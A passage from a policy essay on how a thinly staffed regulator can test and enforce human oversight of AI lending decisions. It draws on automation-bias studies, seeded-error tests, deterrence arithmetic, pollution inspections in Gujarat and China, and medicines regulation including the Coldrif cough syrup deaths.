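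One group decided alone. A second group got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against them. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the gap between nationalities. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

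These reviewers often rejected the AI's recommendations, though. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The AI's bias still affected the professionals' choices because they didn't focus their rejections on the unfair recommendations. Most would also have earned more by following either AI every time.

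The exact percentages may not transfer to a bank, because the payments were only a few euros and repaying money in a game only loosely resembles repaying a loan. A regulator may learn more from the follow-up interviews with 13 participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and didn't want to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted guidance on when to override and complained that nobody told them whether earlier decisions had turned out well.

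More practice may not solve this. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A short exercise beforehand may help, but only a little. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) studied people screening résumés with racially biased AI recommendations, and HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious bias.

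### When review works

Green accepted that reviewers do better in some settings. Child-welfare staff have corrected faulty risk scores. "Cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, has reduced over-reliance.

A lung pathology trial provides some of the best recent evidence. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 assessments after seeing an AI's prediction, which was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). In only 12 of those 120 did a pathologist adopt the AI's error and do worse as a result. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because the count of 12 excludes cases where they would have been wrong without the AI. Still, the result is much better than the radiologists', and the AI's error rate was close to what a bank might see.

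*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets did so 3.9% of the time. But the cadets' background didn't make them more likely to accept correct advice. Both groups had an advantage over the loan officer because they had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends the same order for routine review. This would take a bank more time, but its records would show how often the officer and the software disagree.

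The way a system presents its evidence can help as well. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check debt claims before a court rules against a debtor who hasn't responded. The assistant cited the passages behind its answers. Reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and their time per requirement fell by more than a quarter. These figures measure the combined performance of reviewers and the assistant, so they don't show how often reviewers caught the assistant's mistakes.

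Good oversight is therefore possible, but a regulator can't assume it just because a trained person is present. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) proposed testing oversight and not relying on it where it fails the test. Green had gone further by asking agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

### From checklists to experiments

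*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible tests, from checklists to experiments. A checklist turns the legal duty into items an auditor can check, such as whether the reviewer has been told about automation bias, whether she has had training, and whether there is a stop button. A generalist can do this cheaply, but a bank with nominal oversight can pass every item. Lengthening the list has limited benefit, since an auditor could keep adding required skills and maximum shift lengths forever. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the company is allowed to justify it afterwards.

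Researchers can watch real reviewers for a set period and record whether the reviewers detect problems, intervene when they should and override accurately. They can also compare two oversight designs to see which works better. These methods measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they require people trained in psychology or user research. Results from one bank may not apply to another, and reliable conclusions often take several studies.

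Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment where the result is unclear. That order suits a regulator with thin capacity, but oversight that is only a formality often clearly passes a checklist, so it wouldn't trigger the experiment. Running the experiment at a few randomly chosen banks would avoid this.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental workload and outcomes, rather than just checking that an approval step exists. The costs below are rough guesses for a single bank.

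| Test | What it involves | Rough cost | What a good result proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Reading policies and training records, trying the override button | A day or two for a generalist | The bank has set up the conditions for oversight |
| Log review | Comparing review times and override rates with what the job requires | A few days for someone who can handle data | The officer isn't simply confirming everything |
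| Re-examining overrides | A credit specialist decides the overridden files again | About five hours for 20 files | Most overrides are correct |
| Seeded-error test | Planting known errors and counting how many the officer catches | A few weeks, mostly waiting, plus a specialist to prepare the files | The officer catches a measured share of errors of that kind |
| Experiment | Comparing groups of reviewers who work under different conditions | Months, with trained researchers | A particular design improves detection |

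### What a 2% override rate can hide

A short-staffed regulator is likely to rely on the override rate because it takes one query to the bank's database, but the rate doesn't show whether the officer overrode the right recommendations. If the system is wrong 2% of the time and the officer overrides 2% of its recommendations, the officer could still have overridden correct recommendations and accepted the wrong ones.

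If 20 of the software's recommendations in 1,000 files are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides only those 20. A reviewer who overrides 2% of files at random also makes 20 overrides, but on average only 0.4 of them correct a wrong recommendation. The other 19.6 turn correct decisions into mistakes, so the files end up with about 39 errors, nearly twice as many as the software made alone.

Let *h* be the share of wrong recommendations that the officer overrides (her detection rate) and *f* the share of right ones that she overrides. If *q* is again the system's error rate, her override rate is

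*r* = *q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

The inspector knows *r* and perhaps *q*, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. For yes-or-no decisions, the share still wrong after review is *q* + *r* − 2*qh*. This is lower than *q* only if more than half of the officer's overrides are correct. A high override rate can therefore be a bad sign, as it arguably was in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

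An override rate of zero is easier to interpret. With 200 files a day and a 2% error rate, the chance that a day's files contain no errors is under 2%, so an officer who confirms them all has almost certainly missed something. The bank may reply that its system errs far less often, but proving this takes work. Lijo calculates that someone would have to audit 352 outputs in a row and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%.

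An inspector can learn more by having a specialist re-examine the overrides, which takes about five hours. Suppose the officer overrode the system in 20 of 1,000 cases, and the specialist finds that 18 of those overrides were correct. If the system errs 2% of the time, the officer caught 18 of 20 errors. But if it errs 6% of the time on this bank's applicants, she caught only 18 of 60, or 30%. The estimate of how many errors she catches is therefore only as reliable as the error rate used, which usually comes from the provider.

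### Planting the errors

To measure detection directly, the inspector needs a good number of files in which the software is known to be wrong. Finding 50 among ordinary cases would mean rechecking about 2,500 files at a 2% error rate, or 625 hours at fifteen minutes each. A seeded-error test takes much less time because someone inserts known wrong outputs into the reviewer's work and counts how many she catches, which is essentially what the mammography experiment did.

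With 50 planted errors, the perfect reviewer would catch all 50 and the random reviewer would catch about one. If the loan officer catches 10, her detection rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. She is clearly doing better than overriding at random but still missing most of the errors.

Nobody has set the catch rate the officer must reach to pass. If the law required officers to catch half of such errors, she would fail, since even the top of the interval is well below 50%. If it required 30%, the test would be inconclusive. If the test used 200 planted errors and she still caught 20%, the interval would narrow to about 15% to 26%.

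The test also has to include files in which the software is known to be right, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error. Suppose the officer who catches 20% of errors also overrides 2% of correct recommendations. Her review would then raise the bank's error rate from 2% to about 3.6%, even though she detects errors better than chance.

The planted errors should be rare. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer checked more when told to expect more errors, and an officer who notices that every third file is odd will probably do the same. At 200 files a day, planting one error in every 40 files would give 50 test cases in ten working days. The test can use invented applicants so that no real person gets a refusal letter because of it.

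Choosing the errors is harder, because the choice can largely determine the score. Two recent tests of AI systems that review scientific papers show this, although neither involved human reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. The best systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, and the weakest missed most of the blatant ones. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions. A bank that chose its own test could plant absurd incomes, remove no documents and report an excellent result.

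Litvak did not measure false alarms and couldn't say how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. A test at a bank would have the second problem too. A regulator could reduce it by taking the planted errors from past complaints and using the same mix at every bank. The banks' scores would then be comparable, even if none gave the exact share of real errors that an officer catches.

### How far chimneys and tablets are a guide

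An inspector can check the dust in a chimney or the active ingredient in a tablet by comparing a sample with a numerical limit, and someone who repeats the measurement properly should get much the same answer. Oversight is harder to inspect because it shows only when the system errs. If the system errs in 2% of cases, an inspector who watches an officer handle 40 files has about a 45% chance of seeing no errors at all, in which case a superb reviewer and a careless one could look identical. As with a silent smoke alarm, the inspector then needs a test to find out whether the oversight works.

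The inspector may also have no right answer to check the reviewer's decision against. When a bank refuses a loan, for example, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Fairness is even harder to judge. Langer and colleagues say that its various definitions can't all hold at once, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether a company's reviewer must accept the provider's interpretation. They conclude that many oversight tasks have no stable "true outcome" to measure against, and they think expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove automation bias.

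That seems too pessimistic for plain factual errors. If the software reads an applicant's income as a tenth of the true figure, or counts a stranger's debts as hers, the mistake is clear without a theory of fairness, and seeded-error tests can measure whether the officer catches it. These tests are weaker on discrimination, which is where the Joint Research Centre's professionals failed. An inspector could give different officers files that are identical except for the applicant's gender or nationality and compare the decisions. This would expose direct discrimination, but not a subtler pattern such as a penalty for living in a district where one ethnic group is concentrated.

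The results of an oversight test also go out of date. The bank may hire new officers, update the model or raise the daily target, and any of these could change the detection rate within a week. *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, the later version of the paper by Langer and colleagues, lists when to repeat tests as an unsolved problem.

Some lessons from regulating pollution and medicines can still apply despite these differences. Evidence on how companies respond to the prospect of a visit, a fine or bad publicity should apply to banks if their incentives resemble a factory's. Lessons about checking physical facts and records also apply, because an inspector can compare minutes per file, gaps in a log or the number of trained staff with a fixed standard, much as she would compare a dust reading with a limit. But these checks cover only the conditions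 for good review. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had the relevant information, a warning about the AI and complete freedom to disagree, yet the AI's bias still affected their decisions.

Other lessons can be applied only with a new measurement. In a back-check, someone else repeats a measurement to see whether an auditor or inspector reported truthfully, so there must be a measurement to repeat. If an auditor ticks every box on an oversight checklist, a second auditor with the same checklist will probably tick them too, and both may be wrong about the officer. With a seeded-error test, the second auditor could plant new errors and compare the detection rates. Fines that rise with the size of the violation also require such a number, as does verifying what a bank reports about its own reviewers.

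## What inspections achieve when inspectors are few

A seeded-error test does nothing at a bank that no inspector visits, and a regulator with few inspectors won't reach most banks in a given year. The effect of inspections therefore depends heavily on how companies behave when they expect no inspection.

### The price of skipping real review

Under the enforcement formula given earlier, a bank that cares only about money complies when real review costs less than the expected penalty, which is the chance of inspection times the chance of detection times the fine. Suppose real reviewers cost a bank $60,000 a year. The regulator inspects 2% of deployers annually, an inspection has a 30% chance of detecting nominal oversight, and the fine is $50,000. If every detected violation leads to a fine, the expected penalty is 0.02 × 0.3 × $50,000, or $300 a year, so the bank saves money by not complying.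 At the same inspection and detection rates, the fine would have to exceed $10 million to deter it.

A test that detects 90% of violations would lower that figure to about $3.3 million without extra visits, although each visit would take longer.

The formula leaves out reputation, respect for the law, and the bank's other dealings with its supervisors over licences, capital and mergers. The bank may not want to annoy its supervisors for the sake of $60,000. Some managers also follow a rule because they believe other banks do.

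Other omissions have the opposite effect. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's costs may not care about a fine that arrives after she has changed jobs. The formula also assumes the bank knows the odds, which nobody does when the regulator is new, so a bank may start out cautious and relax after two quiet years.

### Twice the inspections in Gujarat

The best test of whether more inspections help is an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. It began in August 2009 and covered 960 plants, many of them making textiles or dyes.

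The researchers randomly assigned half of the plants to receive extra inspections, which roughly doubled their inspection rate. They also chose at random which of these plants received each extra visit, so officials had no say in where the visits went. The other 480 plants were inspected as usual. According to the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018), the officials who decided how to respond to an inspection report didn't know which group the plant belonged to. A violation should therefore have had the same consequences in both groups, and the researchers' statistical checks found no evidence of a difference.

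The board already inspected far more often than the AI regulator in the example above. In the year before the experiment, the average plant received about 1.2 inspections. But around 40% of plants got fewer visits than the rules required, and more than half of them went the whole year without a recorded pollution reading.

Doubling the visits achieved very little. At the end of the experiment, about 60% of readings in the comparison group were within the legal limits. In one of the supplement's comparisons, that share was 2.5 percentage points higher with the extra inspections, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and average pollution hardly changed. Another comparison found an effect on compliance, but it was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The researchers also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their legal duties, but this had no significant effect.

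Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. Random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves, and ordinary violators had little to fear from an inspection. More visits don't deter much if most of the violations inspectors find have no consequences. At any given point in its dealings with a plant, the board took no further action about 83% of the time. The supplement's estimates imply that this figure was still roughly 70% when the latest reading was more than five times the limit.

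The board could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off when it chose to. In one case in the supplement, it inspected a plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed pollution-control equipment 16 days later. After further inspections, the board apparently found this inadequate and issued a second closure order in May. The plant then changed its production process, and the board let it reopen in June. The case took four inspections and more than nine months.

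To measure the benefit of letting inspectors choose their targets, the researchers built a model in which the regulator picks plants using an imperfect signal of how dirty they are. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. The board concentrated its visits on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which could receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. In simulations, the inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

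The factor of three comes from a model, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits had a weak effect. It is still evidence against the idea that inspectors with discretion will mainly use it to collect bribes or spare their friends. In Gujarat, discretion helped even though the board had poor information about pollution. In the same model, better information would have reduced emissions further.

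### When most companies break the rule

Targeting inspections is harder when violations are widespread. Van Rooij and McAllister (2014) compared pollution enforcement in Brazil, China, Indonesia and Mexico in *Environmental Challenges in Middle-Income Countries*, and argue that enforcement is harder in industrialising middle-income states than in richer or poorer ones. Poor countries have less industry to regulate. In many rich countries, years of pressure from the public and the state have helped to build the cost of preventing pollution into prices. Middle-income states often have serious industrial pollution, few inspectors and low public awareness, and economic interests overwhelm environmental ones.

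Weak enforcement encourages violations, which weaken enforcement further when they become widespread. Once breaking the rule is normal, market prices no longer include the cost of following it. A factory that pays to clean up can then lose business to one that doesn't.

With a fixed staff, a regulator can penalize a smaller share of violators as their number grows. Suppose an AI regulator has enough staff to take ten cases a year all the way to a penalty. If 20 banks have oversight in name only, each has a 50% chance of a penalty that year, but if 500 do, the chance is 2%. A state with thin capacity should therefore probably introduce the oversight duty one sector at a time, starting with few enough companies that it can pursue the violators. This also supports Chowdhury and Das's preference for a single regulator working on two or three sectors.

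Applying the vicious circle to AI is an inference, and it holds only if banks compete on the cost of review. A few reviewers probably affect a bank's prices less than pollution equipment affects a power plant's, so an honest bank may not lose much business to its rivals. An online lender that advertises decisions in sixty seconds would lose more, because careful review would take away the speed it sells.

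More detailed evidence from Mexico suggests that companies respond far more to their own penalties than to other companies'. *Environmental deterrence in developing countries* studied major toxic polluters there. When a plant committed an additional serious violation and the authorities fined it, its annual toxic releases fell by more than 50%. Higher fines on other major facilities in the same municipality reduced a plant's releases by only 0.1%. The two figures measure different changes, so they can't be compared directly. Some of the fined plants may also have had an unusually bad year and would have improved without the fine. But the gap is large, which is discouraging for a regulator that hopes to deter a whole industry by punishing one company.

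### What happened in China when the inspectors left

Legal Planet's *China's Pollution Challenge* (2014) explained that China's local environmental bureaus got most of their budgets from local governments with close ties to the polluting companies. The bureaus also drew a significant part of their money from pollution fees, so cleaner factories meant less money for enforcement. An AI regulator that depended on fines could end up with a similar interest in continued violations.

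Van Rooij, Zhu and colleagues found in *Centralizing trends and pollution law enforcement in China* that enforcement became stricter and more frequent as China's central government gradually took more control, but this had only minor effects on pollution.

Late in 2015 Beijing began sending teams of central inspectors to each province for about a month at a time, and by the end of 2017 they had covered all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China. The teams made unannounced visits to companies, took complaints from the public and reviewed the work of local officials. Karplus and Wu (2019), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, report that the authorities punished over 29,000 companies, detained 1,527 people and held almost 18,000 officials accountable. Fines came to 1.4 billion yuan (US$224 million), about US$7,700 per punished company. A fine of that size wouldn't deter a power station, so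 the threat of closure or detention probably had more effect.

Karplus and Wu measured the effect of inspections at 973 coal power plants in 89 cities, using hourly sulphur dioxide readings from the air monitor nearest each plant. They compared plants in provinces under inspection with plants elsewhere, before, during and after the visits. Sulphur dioxide fell by about 22–24% (25–27 log points) while the inspectors were present, then gradually rose. City averages had converged again about eight weeks after the inspectors left, and the plant-level estimates returned to their starting point within 24 to 36 weeks.

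About 80% of the plants already had scrubbers, which remove nearly all the sulphur dioxide from a chimney's gases when they work properly. But running a scrubber takes labour and energy, and regulators can't easily tell when a plant has switched one off. The plants reduced their output by roughly 3–7% during the visits, too little to explain the whole drop in pollution. Karplus and Wu conclude that the plants must also have been running their scrubbers more. After the visits, output rose above its earlier level for nearly six months, as though the plants were catching up on postponed work.

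The sharp fall in pollution and the later return to old habits best fit the explanation that managers knew what to do but had too little reason to do it once the inspectors had gone. If managers had lacked the know-how, the inspections would have taught them and pollution would have stayed low. If they had lacked only awareness, Karplus and Wu argue, a crackdown would have had no effect, because awareness alone doesn't enable a company to act.

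State-owned plants that answered to provincial or national authorities returned to their old pollution levels fastest. These plants outranked the city bureau that was supposed to supervise them. An AI authority could have the same trouble supervising a state bank or the ministry that pays its salaries.

In *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections* (2023), Wu found that a second round of the campaign two years later had weaker effects than the first, as plants learned how serious the campaign really was. But direct attention from the central government may have prolonged the campaign's effect at plants that outranked their local regulators.

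Other studies differ on which pollutants fell and for how long. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, which covered 285 cities, found improvements that mostly faded, although sulphur dioxide and coarse dust didn't rebound. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* used regression discontinuity, which tests for a sudden change at a cut-off, and found reductions in dust and carbon monoxide but none in sulphur dioxide. Karplus and Wu found that pollution had already started to fall in the weeks before the inspectors arrived, so a sudden change on the day they arrived might be hard to detect. Differences between city-wide air and air near power plants could also explain some of the disagreement.

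A more encouraging study by Gu and Liu, summarised by Inderscience (2026), found that heavily polluting companies became more productive after the inspections, on a measure that accounts for environmental damage. The companies had invested in cleaner technology and better processes, and temporary production cuts don't seem to explain most of the gains.

These findings may be compatible with the power plants' relapse, because a company that buys cleaner equipment usually keeps it after the inspector leaves but can stop running a scrubber the next day. If banks behave similarly, a month of intensive AI inspections could leave them with better screens, fuller logs and a working override button, but their loan officers could go back to spending forty seconds on each file. This inference assumes that careful review is a daily expense that a bank can drop unnoticed.

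China has since made the inspections permanent. *New round of central environmental inspections under upgraded rules* (China Policy, 2025) reports that regulations issued in May 2025 gave the inspections a higher legal status, and that teams went directly to three large state-owned power companies as well as to five regions. Inspecting companies directly seems a sensible approach when they outrank their local regulator. Inspectors still found failures. In June 2025, *Inspectors rip cities over air pollution management* (Hou and Yuan, 2025) reported that teams had criticised three cities for failing to ensure that companies completed emissions upgrades on time.

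### Whether more visits would help with AI

The evidence from Gujarat and China suggests that extra visits alone would do little for human oversight. For visits to work, inspectors have to detect oversight that exists only on paper, detection has to have consequences, and the bank has to expect another visit. A new AI regulator would probably do badly on all three at first.

The Chinese result is harder to apply to banks because the power plants knew how to run a scrubber and lacked the incentive, whereas banks may not know how to organise good review. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals were free to reject biased advice but still let it affect their decisions. A first visit could therefore have more lasting value as advice at a bank than it had at a power plant. But a regulator can also give advice through a manual or a seminar, so it shouldn't use scarce inspectors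 mainly for that.

Inspectors of AI systems also have an advantage, because decision logs cover the months before they arrive. If a bank's loan officer spent forty seconds on each file until the bank learned of the inspection and fifteen minutes afterward, the timestamps will show the change. Inspectors should ask for records from a period when the bank wasn't expecting them. This works only if the bank kept the log and did not alter it.

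### Choosing whom to visit

The authority imagined earlier could make 120 visits a year to 2,400 deployers, so spreading them evenly would give each deployer a 5% chance of a visit that year. An AI regulator should instead target its visits, as Gujarat's inspectors would have. Lending is often concentrated in a few large banks. If ten banks handled most of the country's loan applications, the authority could visit each of them once a quarter using only 40 of its 120 visits.

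If each visit has a 30% chance of detecting nominal oversight, the chance that at least one of four visits detects it is 76%. A large bank might save $600,000 a year by skipping real review, ten times as much as the bank in the first example, and a fine of about $790,000 would be enough to deter it. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the four visits as independent, when an inspector who uses the same checklist each time will probably keep missing the same thing.

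Size is a crude guide to harm, but it may be good enough for choosing whom to inspect. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that the US workplace safety regulator could have averted up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, and it is simpler because the regulator doesn't have to predict how each company would respond to a visit.

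The American regulator had years of injury records to learn from, though, and a new AI regulator will have almost nothing. It could start with facts that a register or a short questionnaire would supply:

- how many people the system affects in a year, and how badly an error would hurt them
- how many decisions each reviewer handles per day
- whether the provider has used an exemption to keep the system out of the strict class
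- whether the bank failed its last inspection.

The second item is probably the most informative, since a reviewer who handles two hundred files a day can't be reading them carefully. Banks may understate the number, but the figure they report gives the inspector a specific claim to check.

Complaints are a less reliable guide for inspectors than they seem. Karplus and Wu found that Chinese citizens were no more likely to complain about the dirtier power plants, and Wu found that citizens complained about polluters ranging from barbecue stalls to aluminium smelters. J-PAL's *Environmental inspections for pollution regulation enforcement in China* adds that companies frequently file biased complaints about their competitors. A rejected loan applicant is even less likely to identify the worst AI system, because she may not know that AI was involved in the decision.

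The same page describes a randomised trial that tries a different source of information. The researchers search companies' hourly emissions data for readings above the limit or suspicious patterns, such as the same reading appearing repeatedly. They then pass their findings for some of the 297 companies to the central inspectors. The trial has no results yet. An AI regulator could look for similar signs in decision logs, such as an officer who spends exactly the same time on every file.

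The regulator should also keep some visits random, perhaps 30 of the 120. Random visits were a poor way to reduce pollution in Gujarat, but they are the only way to learn how common nominal oversight is among companies that nobody suspects. If a reliable test found it at 15 of 30 randomly chosen deployers, the true share would probably lie between about 33% and 67%, a wide range but still far better than a guess. With random visits, a small lender also can't be certain of escaping inspection, and an official can't as easily take bribes to keep a company off the list.

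### What an inspector without technical training can check

Most inspectors in a small authority will be generalists on loan from other ministries. They can still learn a lot, because many of the conditions for real human review are ordinary facts about a workplace.

An inspector could start with the payroll. Suppose the bank says that officers individually reviewed all 60,000 applications its system scored last year. At fifteen minutes each, that is 15,000 hours of work, or more than nine officers working 1,600 hours a year. If the payroll lists only two officers, they had at most 3,200 hours, or a little over three minutes per file. This check requires no knowledge of machine learning, and a bank would find it hard to fake payroll records for seven more employees. Similarly, an inspector at a power plant could check whether it had bought the energy its scrubber needs.

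Next, the inspector could sit beside the officer for an hour, noting what the screen shows and how many clicks an override takes. She could also ask, with the manager out of the room, when the officer last overrode the system and what happened afterwards. It would be useful to learn that the officer can't remember a case, or was told off for one. Then she could ask the bank to demonstrate how it would stop the system, and find out who has the authority to do it on a Friday evening.

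She couldn't tell whether the system's recommendations were correct, whether the log was complete, or whether the provider had changed the model since the last assessment. Those questions need specialists, and the authority may have only two or three. It could keep them at headquarters to prepare seeded-error tests for generalists to run at the banks. Without such a test, inspectors can easily end up just checking certificates. Even the inspectors in Gujarat, who had a physical quantity to measure, recorded no reading at most plants in a typical year.

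### A few visits and very large fines

A regulator with few inspectors can try to compensate by making few visits and imposing very large fines, which are easy to write into law. In the deterrence formula, only the product of the three terms matters, so a $10 million fine with a 2% chance of inspection deters a bank that cares only about money as much as a $200,000 fine with annual visits. The state also saves most of the inspectors' salaries. Large fines attract newspaper coverage too, so companies that have never been inspected will hear about them.

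The approach could work for the largest companies. In the EU, the maximum fine for breaching the oversight duties is at least €15 million for any company that isn't small, which is more than the $10 million needed in the example. But many companies can't pay that much. A lender with a turnover of $5 million would go bankrupt long before it had paid the full amount, and the EU's limit of 3% of turnover for smaller companies would cap its fine at $150,000. Vietnamese lawmakers were uneasy about a general maximum of around $115,500, just over 1% of the required amount.

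Officials may also hesitate to use a very large penalty. If raising the fine from $50,000 to $10 million means that only one detected violation in ten ends in a fine, the expected penalty is $6,000 a year, a tenth of what the bank saves. Closing a factory is arguably a similar penalty, since it is drastic and unpopular, and Gujarat's board mostly left plants alone even when it knew they were violating the limits. Shutting off a bank's lending system would also anger customers.

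Corruption makes this worse. If an inspector can impose a $10 million fine, both she and the bank gain if the bank pays her $100,000 to find nothing. Pande and Ryan, two of the researchers behind the Gujarat experiment, note in lecture slides on regulation (IGC, 2023) that weaker contracts and more corruption aggravate such problems in low-capacity states. Sending two inspectors from different offices would help, but it would use up the staff time that large fines were supposed to save.

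Mistakes are a particular problem for AI oversight, because inspectors can measure dust far more reliably than they can measure a person's judgment. Suppose inspections wrongly find nominal oversight at 5% of the inspected banks that have working oversight. With a $10 million fine, a compliant bank then faces an expected penalty of 0.02 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $10,000 a year. Real review therefore reduces a bank's risk by less, because the bank can pay for good reviewers and still be fined. Subtracting the 5% chance of a false alarm from the 30% chance of detection in the formula leaves 25%, which raises the fine needed for deterrence to $12 million. Courts would have good reason to be strict about evidence before upholding a fine of that size against a bank that may have done nothing wrong.

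The results from Mexico are also evidence against relying on a few high-profile cases, since plants there barely reacted to their neighbours' fines. AI companies might react more, particularly if they belong to a small industry whose lawyers follow the same news, but nobody has tested this.

A small regulator would probably do better to fine violators moderately and inspect them repeatedly. A bank that fails an inspection could go on a list for annual visits over the next three years. With a visit every year and the same 30% chance of detection, any fine above $200,000 makes real review cheaper for the bank in the first example. This does little to deter banks that have never failed an inspection, and visits to listed banks leave fewer for the rest. But many banks could pay $200,000, and an official might be willing to demand it.

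## How medicines regulators manage with small staffs

Medicines regulators have rationed inspections for decades, since even a rich country can test only a tiny share of the pills its people take. They check each medicine at three points, so that a later check can catch what an earlier one missed, and they use other regulators' work. Both methods could suit an AI authority with a dozen staff, although all three checks can miss the same product, as they did with a cough syrup in India.

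### Three checks on one medicine

Before selling a medicine, a company submits a dossier containing the recipe, the manufacturing method and evidence that the product is safe and works. Specialists read it and approve or refuse the product. This is desk work, and one approval covers every bottle of it the company makes, as long as the recipe stays the same.

Inspectors at a medicine factory look at the cleanliness of the equipment, the tests the company runs on its ingredients and the records it keeps for each batch. Nobody can watch every batch, so inspectors mostly check the company's own quality control, which has to work when no inspector is there.

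Inspectors also collect samples from shops, hospitals and warehouses and send them to a laboratory. This is the only check on what patients take. A sound medicine can spoil in a hot storeroom, and a counterfeit may have been made somewhere other than the approved factory.

An AI authority would have rough counterparts to all three. The conformity assessment resembles the dossier review, and a visit to the provider or deployer resembles the factory inspection. Re-examining decided loan files, or planting errors among them, comes closest to sampling.

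### How the WHO grades regulators

The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses national regulators on functions such as approving products, inspecting factories, testing samples and tracking side effects. It gives each regulator a maturity level from 1 to 4. At level 1, a country has only some elements of a regulatory system, and at level 2 the system is still developing. At level 3, the system is stable, works well and its parts work together. A level 4 system also performs at an advanced level and continuously improves.

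Most countries are below level 3. WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) puts the share with weak or inadequate systems at 70%. If that means levels 1 and 2, nearly 60 countries have reached level 3 or higher. In August 2026 Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach level 3, according to WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*. The WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) had counted two in 2018 and seven in 2025, but those counts leave out Egypt, which is one of the ten but not in the WHO region. Of the region's 47 states, 45 had assessed themselves, but WHO had formally assessed only 15.

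Rwanda and Ghana are among the ten, although their AI regulators barely exist. A state with little money can evidently build a competent regulator in one field, but it takes a long time. Mozambique needed years of work with WHO to do it.

A maturity level may also cover only one kind of product. WHO's *List of transitional WLAs*, a register of authorities whose work others may use, puts Vietnam at level 3 for vaccines only. India's national regulator also holds level 3 for vaccines, according to *WHO designates new WHO-Listed Authorities, strengthening global access to quality-assured medical products* (2025). That level does not measure how well India regulates other products, such as cough syrup.

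### How Coldrif got through

In September 2025, children in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh began dying after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup that Sresan Pharmaceuticals made in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. Twenty-three died, according to the Free Press Journal's *CAG report reveals Tamil Nadu drug testing lapses as 23 children die*. The syrup was 46–48% diethylene glycol, a toxic industrial solvent, against a legal limit of 0.1%. In 2022, health authorities had already linked Indian-made syrups with similar contamination to children's deaths in the Gambia and Uzbekistan.

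A dossier review could hardly have prevented this contamination, because the recipe a reviewer reads doesn't include diethylene glycol. The chemical usually gets in when a manufacturer uses a contaminated or industrial-grade solvent in place of a pharmaceutical one.

A factory inspection would have had a much better chance of catching the problem. India's rules require one at least once a year, but the Coldrif factory had gone at least 14 years without one, according to a Tamil Nadu Health Development Association report that The South First covered in March 2026 in *TNHDA flags regulatory gaps in drug monitoring after toxic cough syrup tragedy*.

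India's Comptroller and Auditor General had already reported in *Adequacy and Effectiveness of Regulatory Mechanisms* (2024) that Tamil Nadu's drug inspectors missed their inspection targets by 34–40% and their sampling targets by 45–54%. The auditor blamed vacant inspector posts. In 2020–21, inspectors made 62,358 of 100,800 planned visits, according to NDTV's *A revelation from Centre's 2024 audit on drug testing amid syrup tragedy*. The Free Press Journal reported that the state had filled 344 of 488 posts, leaving almost 30% vacant.

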